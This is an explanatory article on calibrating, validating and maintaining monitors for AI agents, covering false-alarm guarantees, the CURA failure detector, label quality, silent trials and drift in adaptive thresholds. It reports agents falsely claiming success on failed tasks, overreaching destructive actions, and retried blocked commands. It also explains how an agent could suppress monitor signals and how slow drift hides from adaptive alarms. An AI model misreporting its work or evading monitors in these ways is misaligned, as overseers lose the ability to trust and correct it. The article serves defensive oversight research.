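The developer lists candidate thresholds in advance and tests them from the highest down. For each one, they count the false alarms among the calibration runs and calculate the probability of seeing that few or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the limit. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and they try the next one down. Otherwise, they stop and use the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure, trying many thresholds doesn't add to the risk of error.

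Suppose a threshold raises no false alarms on *n* independent acceptable runs. If the true rate were α, the probability of that would be (1 − α)ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%,

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

This gives the smallest number of runs that can support each limit:

| False-alarm limit, per run | Runs needed for conformal calibration | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
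| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of runs, the threshold has to be at least as high as the highest score in the calibration set, so one run with an unusually high score can make the monitor miss many failures. More runs allow a lower threshold. With 49 runs and a 10% limit, Learn-then-Test allows one false alarm, because the probability of seeing at most one would be 3.7% if the true rate were 10%. The probability of at most two would be 12%, which is too high. The threshold therefore rises from the 45th score to the 48th, which gives the developer more confidence that the limit holds but makes the monitor miss more failures.

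*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read an LLM's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One set of web tasks provided only 23 independent acceptable cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold. Gao points out that the monitor's false-alarm rate was zero only because it never raised an alarm, and that this shouldn't count as a success.

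In another test, an agent attempted each task ten times, and the tasks contained planted instructions. Gao counted a false alarm on a task if any attempt in which the agent behaved safely raised an alarm. Thresholds set for a 10% limit produced false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of the test tasks. The 95% confidence level accounts for chance variation in which calibration runs were drawn, but not for differences between the test tasks and the calibration tasks.

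The confidence calculation also requires the runs to be independent, which is stricter than exchangeability. Ten attempts at one task tend to go well or badly together, so they provide less evidence than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

### Checking at every step

The more steps a monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm somewhere in a sound run. Calibrating the threshold on each run's highest score avoids this problem, because that score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one step's score does.

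If scores normally rise halfway through a task, however, a single threshold for the whole run has to be high enough to limit false alarms at that point, and early signs of trouble may not reach it.

One solution is a threshold that varies over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one for robots whose control model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network scores each step from the control model's internal representations. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful calibration runs plus a margin. The margin is wider in the middle of a run, where successful runs' scores vary more, and narrower at the start. The method chooses all the margins together so that the false-alarm limit applies to whole runs. One way to do this is to take each calibration run's largest rise above the average, relative to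 the usual spread at that moment, and apply the rank rule to those values.

Park and colleagues report that the monitor's balanced accuracy with a control model called OpenVLA was 85% on familiar tasks and 83% on new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. They averaged these figures over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%, so they don't show whether the monitor stayed within each limit. Those limits are also high for a robot that can't easily resume after a stop.

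*ReAP* (2026), which describes another robot monitor, compares this kind of band with a pointwise method that sets each moment's threshold from the scores at that moment alone. The pointwise method limits false alarms at each step but not over the whole run. The paper also compares thresholds that depend on elapsed time with ones that depend on how much of the run is complete. The second kind needs an estimate of how long a live run will last. ReAP has two scores, one for failures already under way and one for failures to come, and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. It calibrates the two thresholds separately, so if each has a 5% limit, together they could raise false alarms on up to 10% of successful runs.

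An anytime-valid test is another solution. It works like starting with a stake of 1 and betting at every step that the run is going wrong, at odds that are fair if the run is going well. Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 10. Similarly, if the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long the run lasts.

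To place a bet, the monitor can calculate *p*, the share of scores from acceptable runs that are at least as high as the current one, and multiply the stake by 1/(2√*p*). A typical score with *p* = 0.64 shrinks the stake to 0.625 of its value. A high score with *p* = 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5, so three of these in a row raise a stake of 1 to 15.6, which triggers an alarm if the false-alarm limit is 10%. The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, so it fails if one high score makes another more likely even in acceptable runs.

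*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to scores from models that check an agent's work. It compares how likely the scores so far would be in a successful run and in an unsuccessful one. A developer has to estimate these probabilities from data. Errors in the estimates can break the test's guarantee on the false-alarm rate, so the method includes an extra procedure to control that rate.

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether this added complexity is worthwhile by giving a single fixed threshold and two versions of E-valuator the same scores and calibration data. On mathematics problems, the single threshold caught roughly as many wrong solutions as the more conservative version of E-valuator, but flagged them about halfway through, much earlier than that version did. The anytime-valid version caught more at strict false-alarm limits, but it exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on solutions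 by a small Mistral model.

In the tests on harmful text, the single threshold caught the most in one dataset and the careful version of E-valuator caught the most in the other. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. Every method caught nearly all the harmful text in the dataset where the scores came from a model trained for it, but none reached 80% in the other, where the scores came from a general safety model. These tests don't show how well a fixed threshold would work on long agent runs, where a slow build-up of small problems may be the main sign of failure.

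### CURA

Kumar and colleagues tested that kind of build-up with CURA, which combines a CUSUM alarm with Learn-then-Test. Their agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, such as editing spreadsheets and changing browser settings on a desktop computer, and fully solved 290 and failed 71. Its own reports were a poor warning of failure, because it claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed tasks and never declared that it had failed.

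CURA computes six signals at each step. The first is how often phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" appear in the agent's recent reasoning. The second is how unusual the step's duration, amount of text and screen change are compared with similar actions in successful runs. The third is how far the next screen differs from the one CURA predicted. The other three are the number of tokens (pieces of text) the agent produced, how its visits are spread across screens, and whether it is still reaching new ones. CURA puts the signals on a common scale, adds them up, and feeds the sum into the CUSUM total.

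The researchers chose the alarm level from successful runs, so they needed no labelled failures for this step. The results below come from replaying the alarm on the same successful runs that set the level:

| False-alarm limit | False alarms, per successful run | Failures detected | Median steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

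The 95% confidence requirement keeps the false-alarm rates well below the limits. With 290 successful runs and a 10% limit, Learn-then-Test allows at most 20 false alarms, or 6.9%. The stricter settings give more warning only because the failed runs they catch are mostly long. On any single run, lowering the alarm level can't make the alarm sound later.

Kumar and colleagues then split the successful runs 200 times into separate groups for fitting, calibration and testing. With the 10% limit, the average false-alarm rate on the test runs was 5.6% and the detection rate was 41%. The false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the method allows.

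Failed runs tend to be long, so a much simpler monitor might do as well. After a run has ended, its total number of tokens predicts failure about as well as CURA's more elaborate score for finished runs. The areas under the ROC curve are 0.80 and 0.83, and the difference could be chance. The researchers therefore calibrated two simple alarms in the same way, one with a CUSUM total of tokens and one that sounds after a fixed number of steps:

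| False-alarm limit | CURA | Tokens only | Number of steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 61% | 38% | 47% |

At the 10% false-alarm limit, CURA's advantage is six failures out of 71, so it could easily be smaller or larger on another set of tasks. The advantage is clearer at 20%. A developer who can tolerate only 5% false alarms could count tokens instead of using CURA and catch almost as many failures.

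The benefit of an alarm also depends on what follows it. When the researchers set the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate and stopped every run that triggered an alarm, they saved 28.3% of the tokens, but the share of tasks solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. That loss matches the false-alarm rate, since a tenth of the 290 successful runs is 29, or 8% of all tasks.

Handing over to a stronger model worked better. The researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks with the 20% limit. At an alarm, the stronger model read the task, the plan and the recent steps, and either sent the agent a short correction or made it plan again. It stepped in on 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. The researchers also reran the 46 successful tasks that had raised an alarm, and 8 of these failed. Overall, the number of tasks solved rose from 290 to 305.

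The recovery rate was 33% and the disruption rate was 2.8%. By the formula for rescued and disrupted runs, handing over would therefore help any agent that fails more than about 8% of the time, and this agent failed 20% of the time. However, Kumar and colleagues say that chance differences between reruns could explain 13 of the 23 recoveries. If only 10 recoveries were real, the break-even failure rate would rise to about 16%, and the gain would be small.

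CURA can't detect failures that leave no trace in the agent's behaviour. With the 10% limit, it caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time. It caught only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player, where failed runs usually ended quickly, with the agent confidently claiming success. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan perfectly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about what the user wanted. A monitor would have to read the plan or check the finished document to catch that error.

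The false-alarm limit is also an average over all tasks. On tasks with several applications, 7 of 65 successful runs raised an alarm, compared with none of the 41 successful runs in the image editor and the operating system settings.

The researchers tested CURA only on an agent that wasn't trying to evade it. An agent could easily suppress several of the signals by writing less or avoiding phrases that admit difficulty. The researchers recommend never training an agent against its own monitor, because the agent might learn to suppress these signals.

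### Limiting misses as well

CURA's certificate covers only false alarms. It held in a test where CURA missed more than half of the failures, and it would hold for a monitor that never raised an alarm. Every conformal threshold set from acceptable runs has the same limit, because those runs contain no information about how failures score.

A developer with labelled failures can also limit misses. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for robots, using Learn-then-Test to look for thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below one limit and the detection rate above another. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes before the robot has visibly failed or stalled. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, they choose the one that detects the most failures.

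If the scores of good and bad runs overlap too much, no threshold passes, which shows the developer that the monitor needs better evidence before anyone relies on it. A developer who certified only the false-alarm rate would miss this problem.

When the procedure found a threshold, both limits held in every trial on tasks like those used for calibration, compared with 57% to 71% of trials for other monitors. On new kinds of task, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of trials, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for the other monitors. A threshold that satisfies both limits seems to work better when the tasks change, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

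Verifying a limit on misses also requires many failed runs. The sample sizes are the same as for false alarms, so a developer who wants 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1% of failures needs at least 299 failed runs, and 299 is enough only if the monitor detects every failure. Kumar and colleagues had 71 failed runs from an entire benchmark. Podolinsky and colleagues had to annotate 3,180 robot runs, including when each failure began.

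Harmful actions are rarer still. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real overreaching actions. Even if it had caught all of them, and they were a fair sample, the test would have shown with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 5.6% of such actions. Attackers also make a fair sample hard to get, because they can change their methods once they learn what the monitor catches.

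## Validating a monitor before and after deployment

A threshold with a statistical guarantee may still have been set using bad labels, or tasks unlike the ones the agent will get. Developers validate a monitor to catch these problems before anyone relies on it, and they have to validate it again as the agent changes.

Validating a monitor starts with labels, because every error rate is calculated by comparing the monitor's decisions with them. The developer then needs test data that nobody used for tuning, enough cases that should trigger an alarm and enough that should not, and the right unit for counting alarms. Measuring how the response to an alarm affects the agent's work, and whether the results hold over time, is worthwhile only after these are in place.

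### Labels that mean something

Modgil's three annotators, who flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions in one coding run, seem at first to agree fairly well. The closest pair gave the same verdict on 48 actions, or 86%. But both left most actions unflagged, so they would have agreed on about 78% by flagging at random at the same rates. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

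κ = (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. The other two pairs had kappas of 0.09 and −0.18. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that covers all three annotators, was 0.05, while the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

Labels that disagree this much are a poor test of a monitor. A monitor that copied the annotator with 6 flags would have an F1 of 43 out of 100 when measured against the annotator with 8. Modgil also had language models decide when to interrupt, and two identical runs of one judge scored 55 and 22 against the same annotator, so a twenty-point gain on this test may not mean that a monitor has improved.

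The right label also depends on the monitor's job. The agent in this run eventually fixed its bug, so for a monitor that predicts failed runs, any alarm during the run would be false, even if interrupting the agent seemed sensible at the time.

People agree much better when the task determines the right answer. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, built a small test in which an agent sees three items and a request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam. Either only one item fits or the request is ambiguous. An agent that asks which draft to ship when only one fits needs correcting. An independent annotator's verdicts on 60 cases agreed with a fixed rule at a kappa of 0.90.

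Real coding tasks are messier, but a developer can label facts instead of impressions, such as whether a command deleted anything outside what the user authorised, or whether the finished code passed tests that the agent couldn't see. Two people should label a sample independently, and if they often disagree, the developer should rewrite the labelling instructions before measuring anything else. If they still disagree on some cases, it's more honest to report the monitor's error rates against each person's labels than to treat one person as correct.

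Label errors distort a monitor's measured detection rate most when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and labellers correctly mark those 10 but wrongly mark 0.5% of the acceptable actions, about 50, as harmful. A perfect monitor would flag only the 10 harmful actions, so its measured detection rate would be 10 of the 60 actions labelled harmful, or 17%.

The monitor also needs a basic check that its score can fall. The "saturation trap" in Modgil's title concerns a monitor that estimated an agent's "frustration" on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised an alarm at 0.7. In all five runs tested, the score passed 0.7 by action 21 and stayed there, so this alarm sounded on 39% to 80% of actions. Modgil first concluded that the agents never showed signs of recovering. A later correction attributed the stuck score to the software, which never let the score decay between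 actions and had no rule among its eight that could lower it. The software had passed all 306 automated tests. A simulated run in which the trouble clears up would have exposed the problem quickly.

### Test data that nobody tuned on

Steps from one run share a task, a codebase and the agent's earlier mistakes. If a developer trains a monitor on half of a run's steps and tests it on the other half, the monitor can score well by relying on features specific to that run. Splitting two attempts at the same task between training and testing causes the same problem. The developer should therefore assign whole tasks to training, calibration or testing, and keep nearly identical tasks in the same set. For example, Zavattari and colleagues' cases come in pairs with the same request but different items, and both cases in a pair go into the same set.

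Published data sets don't always keep test data separate from training data. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one test set also appeared in its official training set. Leaving them out lowered the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm limit only from 71.9% to 70.7%, but nobody could have known the effect was that small without checking.

Related test cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, and reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models running auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate of such attacks would be 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If all ten attempts at a scenario always have the same outcome, the test amounts to 72 cases, and the limit is 4.1%. The result is also weak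 evidence of what the monitor added, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the same models ran without it.

A test set is no longer independent once someone has used it to adjust the monitor. Anthropic tuned the quick stage of auto mode on its set of real overreaching actions. These appear to be the same 52 actions used to calculate the published miss rates, so the classifier may well miss a larger share of other overreaching actions.

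The later work with Apollo Research avoided this problem. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, and Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier improved on these unseen attacks too. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks, as it did across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the new version missed about 8%.

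### Enough cases of both kinds

Anthropic's two main error rates for auto mode come from samples of very different sizes, and 95% confidence intervals show how much this matters. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a possible true rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of a count at least as low, is below 2.5%.

| | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
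|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on real overreaching actions | 9 of 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| False alarms on real tool calls | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |

Auto mode lets through about one overreaching action in twelve at the low end of the first interval and nearly one in three at the high end. Anthropic would need about 220 such actions to estimate the miss rate to within 5 percentage points, because halving the interval requires a sample four times as large.

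The second interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 10,000 calls as independent. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs the calls came from, but suppose there were 50 runs of 200 calls each, and errors within a run had a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for correlated votes, each run would count as about 10 independent calls, and the interval would be roughly 0.05% to 1.5%.

A developer with the full records can use a cluster bootstrap, which accounts for correlation between steps in the same task without requiring a guess at its size. They draw whole tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, and then recalculate the error rate. After several thousand redraws, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. The method needs a reasonable number of tasks, and it doesn't work when the test found no errors, because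 every redraw then gives zero.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

Gao asked what a developer has to show before a monitor's score can justify an alarm. The developer should fix eight things before the test:

- what the monitor predicts
- what other information is available at that moment
- which cases count as the same task
- when the monitor reads its score
- what an alarm is counted against, such as one action or one task
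- which simpler monitor to compare it with
- how to set the threshold
- what the monitor and its alarms cost

The developer then chooses a threshold from calibration cases alone, locks it, and applies it once to test cases from other tasks.

Gao did this in four settings, using monitors that read a language model's internal activations. In the first two rows below, the monitors also read the text.

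| What the monitor predicted | Area under the ROC curve | Detected with a 5% limit | Detected with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt concerned a high-stakes situation | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model would refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent would follow planted instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a web task would fail | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

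None of the monitors met Gao's requirement of 80% detection at both limits. For refusals, there were 372 calibration cases, so the main obstacle at the 5% limit was overlapping scores. For high-stakes prompts, there were only 69, which forced the threshold so high that the actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%. More calibration cases might have raised detection for these prompts. The web tasks had too few independent cases to set any threshold.

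As described earlier, the thresholds didn't keep false alarms within the 10% limit on new tasks with planted instructions. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the main activation monitor would have had less than a 0.2% chance of raising false alarms on at least 14 of the 75 test cases. The new tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores.

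Gao treated ten attempts at each case as one unit, to represent a system that retries. When Gao instead used a single attempt per case, a monitor that read only the text caught anywhere from 5% to 94% of unsafe cases at the 10% limit, depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

At the 10% limit on grouped attempts, the text monitor caught 22 of 38 unsafe cases, and combining text with the model's internal activations did not increase that number. On high-stakes prompts, however, adding activations raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% limit.

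These four settings are case studies, so they don't show how often activation monitors fail in general. Gao also didn't measure the harm an alarm causes or prevents, and argues that a developer can't infer the benefit of intervening from the quality of the alarms.

### Silent trials and paired pilots

In a silent trial, the monitor runs on real work and logs its alarms, but nobody acts on them or shows them to the agent. The developer can measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users, how long its checks take and how much work its alarms would create for reviewers. The developer can also check a failure predictor's alarms against how each flagged run ends, because nobody has intervened to change the outcome.

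Misses are harder to measure. Suppose a monitor leaves 20,000 actions unflagged in a silent trial, and reviewers check a random 500 of them and find one harmful. The best estimate is 40 misses in total, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 220. Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on actions that scored just below the threshold, but the developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total. The monitor prevents no harm during the trial, so the existing protection, such as manual approval, has to stay in place.

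A silent trial can't measure how much alarms disrupt an agent or show how it reacts to a block, because the agent receives neither. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, agents retried blocked commands and triggered further false alarms, none of which would appear in a silent log.

Comparing users who have the monitor with users who don't is an unreliable way to measure its effect. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may well have prevented some harm. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different work, and the comparison leaves out every session that the safety systems didn't flag.

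A paired pilot, such as the 50-task one that Vasudev and colleagues ran, measures disruption because the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the monitor. However, as described earlier, results also vary by chance between attempts. With 7 rescues and 11 disruptions in 100 tasks, for example, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 4.

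A developer can remove much of this noise by starting both attempts at the first alarm, because the monitor has no effect on the agent before then. If the system saves a snapshot at the alarm, the developer can restore it twice in a sandbox and let the agent continue once with the alarm suppressed and once with the normal response. Runs without alarms need no second attempt, so the developer can use the whole budget on the runs that the monitor affects.

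### When the agent or its work changes

A monitor that passes these tests can become unreliable within weeks. CURA's false-alarm rate roughly tripled when its agent got a new planner.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that most activation monitors still worked after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often made them stale. The model usually still carried the relevant signal, but the monitor no longer read it correctly. This failure is not visible in the monitor's output, so the paper recommends revalidating by default whenever further training changes a model's weights.

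Gradual change is harder to detect. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested three kinds of detector by slowly corrupting what simulated agents observed. All three raised alarms quickly when the corruption grew faster than a certain rate, but treated slower corruption as normal variation. In some fragile environments, the agent failed before any detector could respond.

One remedy is to let the monitor adapt. Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its threshold gives a 10% false-alarm rate. If a harmless software update raises every score by 1 and the threshold stays fixed, the false-alarm rate will rise to 39%, and people will soon ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off.

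A fixed monitor can also miss new failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares a robot monitor that keeps learning with a fixed one. In one simulated run, the robot's gripper fingers had wear that its camera couldn't see. The learning monitor raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds, while the fixed monitor's score peaked at 0.71, just below its alarm threshold of 0.73. This run was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often adapting helps.

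### How an adaptive threshold absorbs a slow fault

A common way to adapt is to move the threshold after every step so that the alarm rate stays near a target:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (alarm − α)

Here "alarm" is 1 if the step raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets how fast the threshold moves. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet step lowers it by 0.005. These movements cancel out when one step in ten raises an alarm, so the rate settles at 10%. The method is attractive because it doesn't require labels.

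Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, proves that the same mechanism absorbs faults. Adding up the rule over any period gives

alarms above the target number = (final threshold − starting threshold) / η

If a fault permanently raises every score by 2, the threshold eventually rises by about 2 as well. The fault therefore produces about 2/0.05 = 40 extra alarms in total, and then the alarm rate returns to 10% even though the fault is still present.

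A slow fault is even less visible. If scores rise by 0.001 per step, the threshold climbs at the same speed, which takes 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 extra alarms per step. The alarm rate rises from 10% to 12% and stays there, however far the scores have risen. In one of Atarmla's simulations, a sudden jump of four standard deviations pushed the recent alarm rate to 26% before it fell back, while a gradual rise of eight never pushed it above 14%.

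If an agent gradually began deleting more than users asked for, its monitor's alarm rate could still look healthy. The rule keeps that rate steady, so a steady rate isn't evidence that the agent is behaving well.

Atarmla also shows that a cleverer rule can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a monitor has to tolerate harmless drift of up to 1 point a day in either direction. If a fault raises the scores by 2 points a day while harmless drift lowers them by 1, the scores rise by 1 point a day, as they could from harmless drift alone. No test based only on the scores can tell the two apart. This is the worst case, and a developer who knows that harmless drift is rarely downward could do better. Atarmla's proofs and simulations cover a single score, and the exact figures apply only to this updating rule, but the argument about indistinguishable drifts is general.

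Developers can still get most of the benefit of adapting the threshold without relying on the alarm rate. The simplest precaution is to plot the threshold over time, because a slow fault that pushes scores up will also raise the threshold, even though the alarm rate hardly changes. Developers can also let the threshold move only within a narrow range, and require freshly labelled cases before moving it beyond that range.

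If the developer does watch the alarm rate, the limits for normal variation have to be much tighter than usual. Over 800 steps, a 10% alarm rate would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points if alarms were independent, but the adaptive rule reduces this to 0.4. Atarmla simulated a drift that added 1.2 points to the alarm rate. A check with the tighter limits detected the drift in all 40 runs, while a check with the usual limits detected it in none. Neither check raised a false alarm in runs without drift.

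A fixed reference set provides a stable baseline and should have two parts, old labelled records and a fixed set of tasks. Rescoring the records shows whether the monitor or its threshold has changed, but it can't detect a change in the agent, because the records stay the same. To detect such a change, the developer has to run the current agent on the tasks and label the new runs. Legitimate work changes too, so somebody still has to find out whether a shift away from the reference is harmful.

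Injected test faults measure misses directly. The developer plants known harmful actions in copies of recent runs and counts how many the monitor catches. If an adaptive threshold has gradually risen, this count will fall even while the alarm rate looks normal. The developer must keep the planted cases out of the rule that updates the threshold, because each alarm they cause would raise it. The planted cases also cover only the kinds of harm the developer thought of, so the developer should keep adding new ones.

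### A validation plan for one coding agent

Suppose a company's coding agent completes about 1,000 runs a week. Users currently approve every command that could delete or overwrite data. The company wants to replace these approvals with a monitor that uses a fixed threshold to block unauthorised commands. Before collecting any results, it decides that at most 5% of acceptable runs may contain a false alarm, that the monitor must catch at least 75% of violations, and that false alarms may lower the task completion rate by at most 1 percentage point.

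The results in this table are invented:

| Stage | Cases | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 200 actions, labelled by two people | Kappa of at least 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 300 acceptable runs, each from a different task | False alarms in at most 8 runs | Threshold of 0.72 |
| Test on acceptable work | 300 runs from new tasks | False alarms in at most 15 runs | 10 |
| Test on violations | 200 planted violations, each in a new task | Whole 95% interval above 75% | 170 caught (79% to 90%) |
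| Silent trial | 2,000 real runs over two weeks | False alarms in at most 5% of acceptable runs | 60 runs (3.0%) |
| Paired pilot | The 60 falsely flagged runs, continued both ways | Loss of at most 1 point | 0.3 points |

The calibration stage allows at most 8 false alarms because a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 8 or fewer only 3.4% of the time. People who don't work on the monitor write the planted violations, and the developers don't see them before the test.

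During the silent trial, users keep approving commands by hand. Reviewers check all 66 flagged runs and find 6 real violations, a precision of 9%. The company should therefore warn its reviewers to expect about ten false alarms for every correct one. Reviewers also check 200 unflagged runs and find no violations. The other unflagged runs could still contain up to about 29 missed violations, which is why the requirement for misses depends on the planted ones.

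In the paired pilot, the company restores each falsely flagged run from a snapshot and finishes it both with and without the block. Of the 60 tasks, 8 succeed only without the block and 2 succeed only with it, a net loss of 6 tasks, or 10%. Since false alarms affect 3% of runs, the loss across all runs is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.6. A pilot that repeated whole tasks would have needed thousands of tasks to reach the same precision.

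The company then turns the monitor on. Each week, reviewers check every blocked run. Each month, the company plants 100 new violations in sandboxed copies of recent runs. It withdraws the monitor, which means going back to approval by hand and returning the monitor to silent operation, if any of these happens:

- The monitor catches 75 or fewer of the month's 100 planted violations.
- More than 65 of the week's 1,000 or so acceptable runs contain a false alarm.
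- The monitor misses a violation that destroys data the company can't restore.
- Somebody changes the agent's model, the monitor's model or the agent's tools.

If the monitor still catches 85% of violations, the first condition will force a needless withdrawal in about 0.6% of months, or 7% of years. If detection falls to 70%, the condition has an 89% chance of triggering within a month. The second condition will almost never trigger at a false-alarm rate of 3%, but has about a 95% chance of triggering in a week when the rate is 8%.

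After a planned change of model or tools, the company can turn the monitor back on once it passes the tests again. After a failure, the company first has to find the cause and recalibrate the monitor. It then has to test the monitor on new tasks with new planted violations, because developers who have studied the old failures may have fixed only those.
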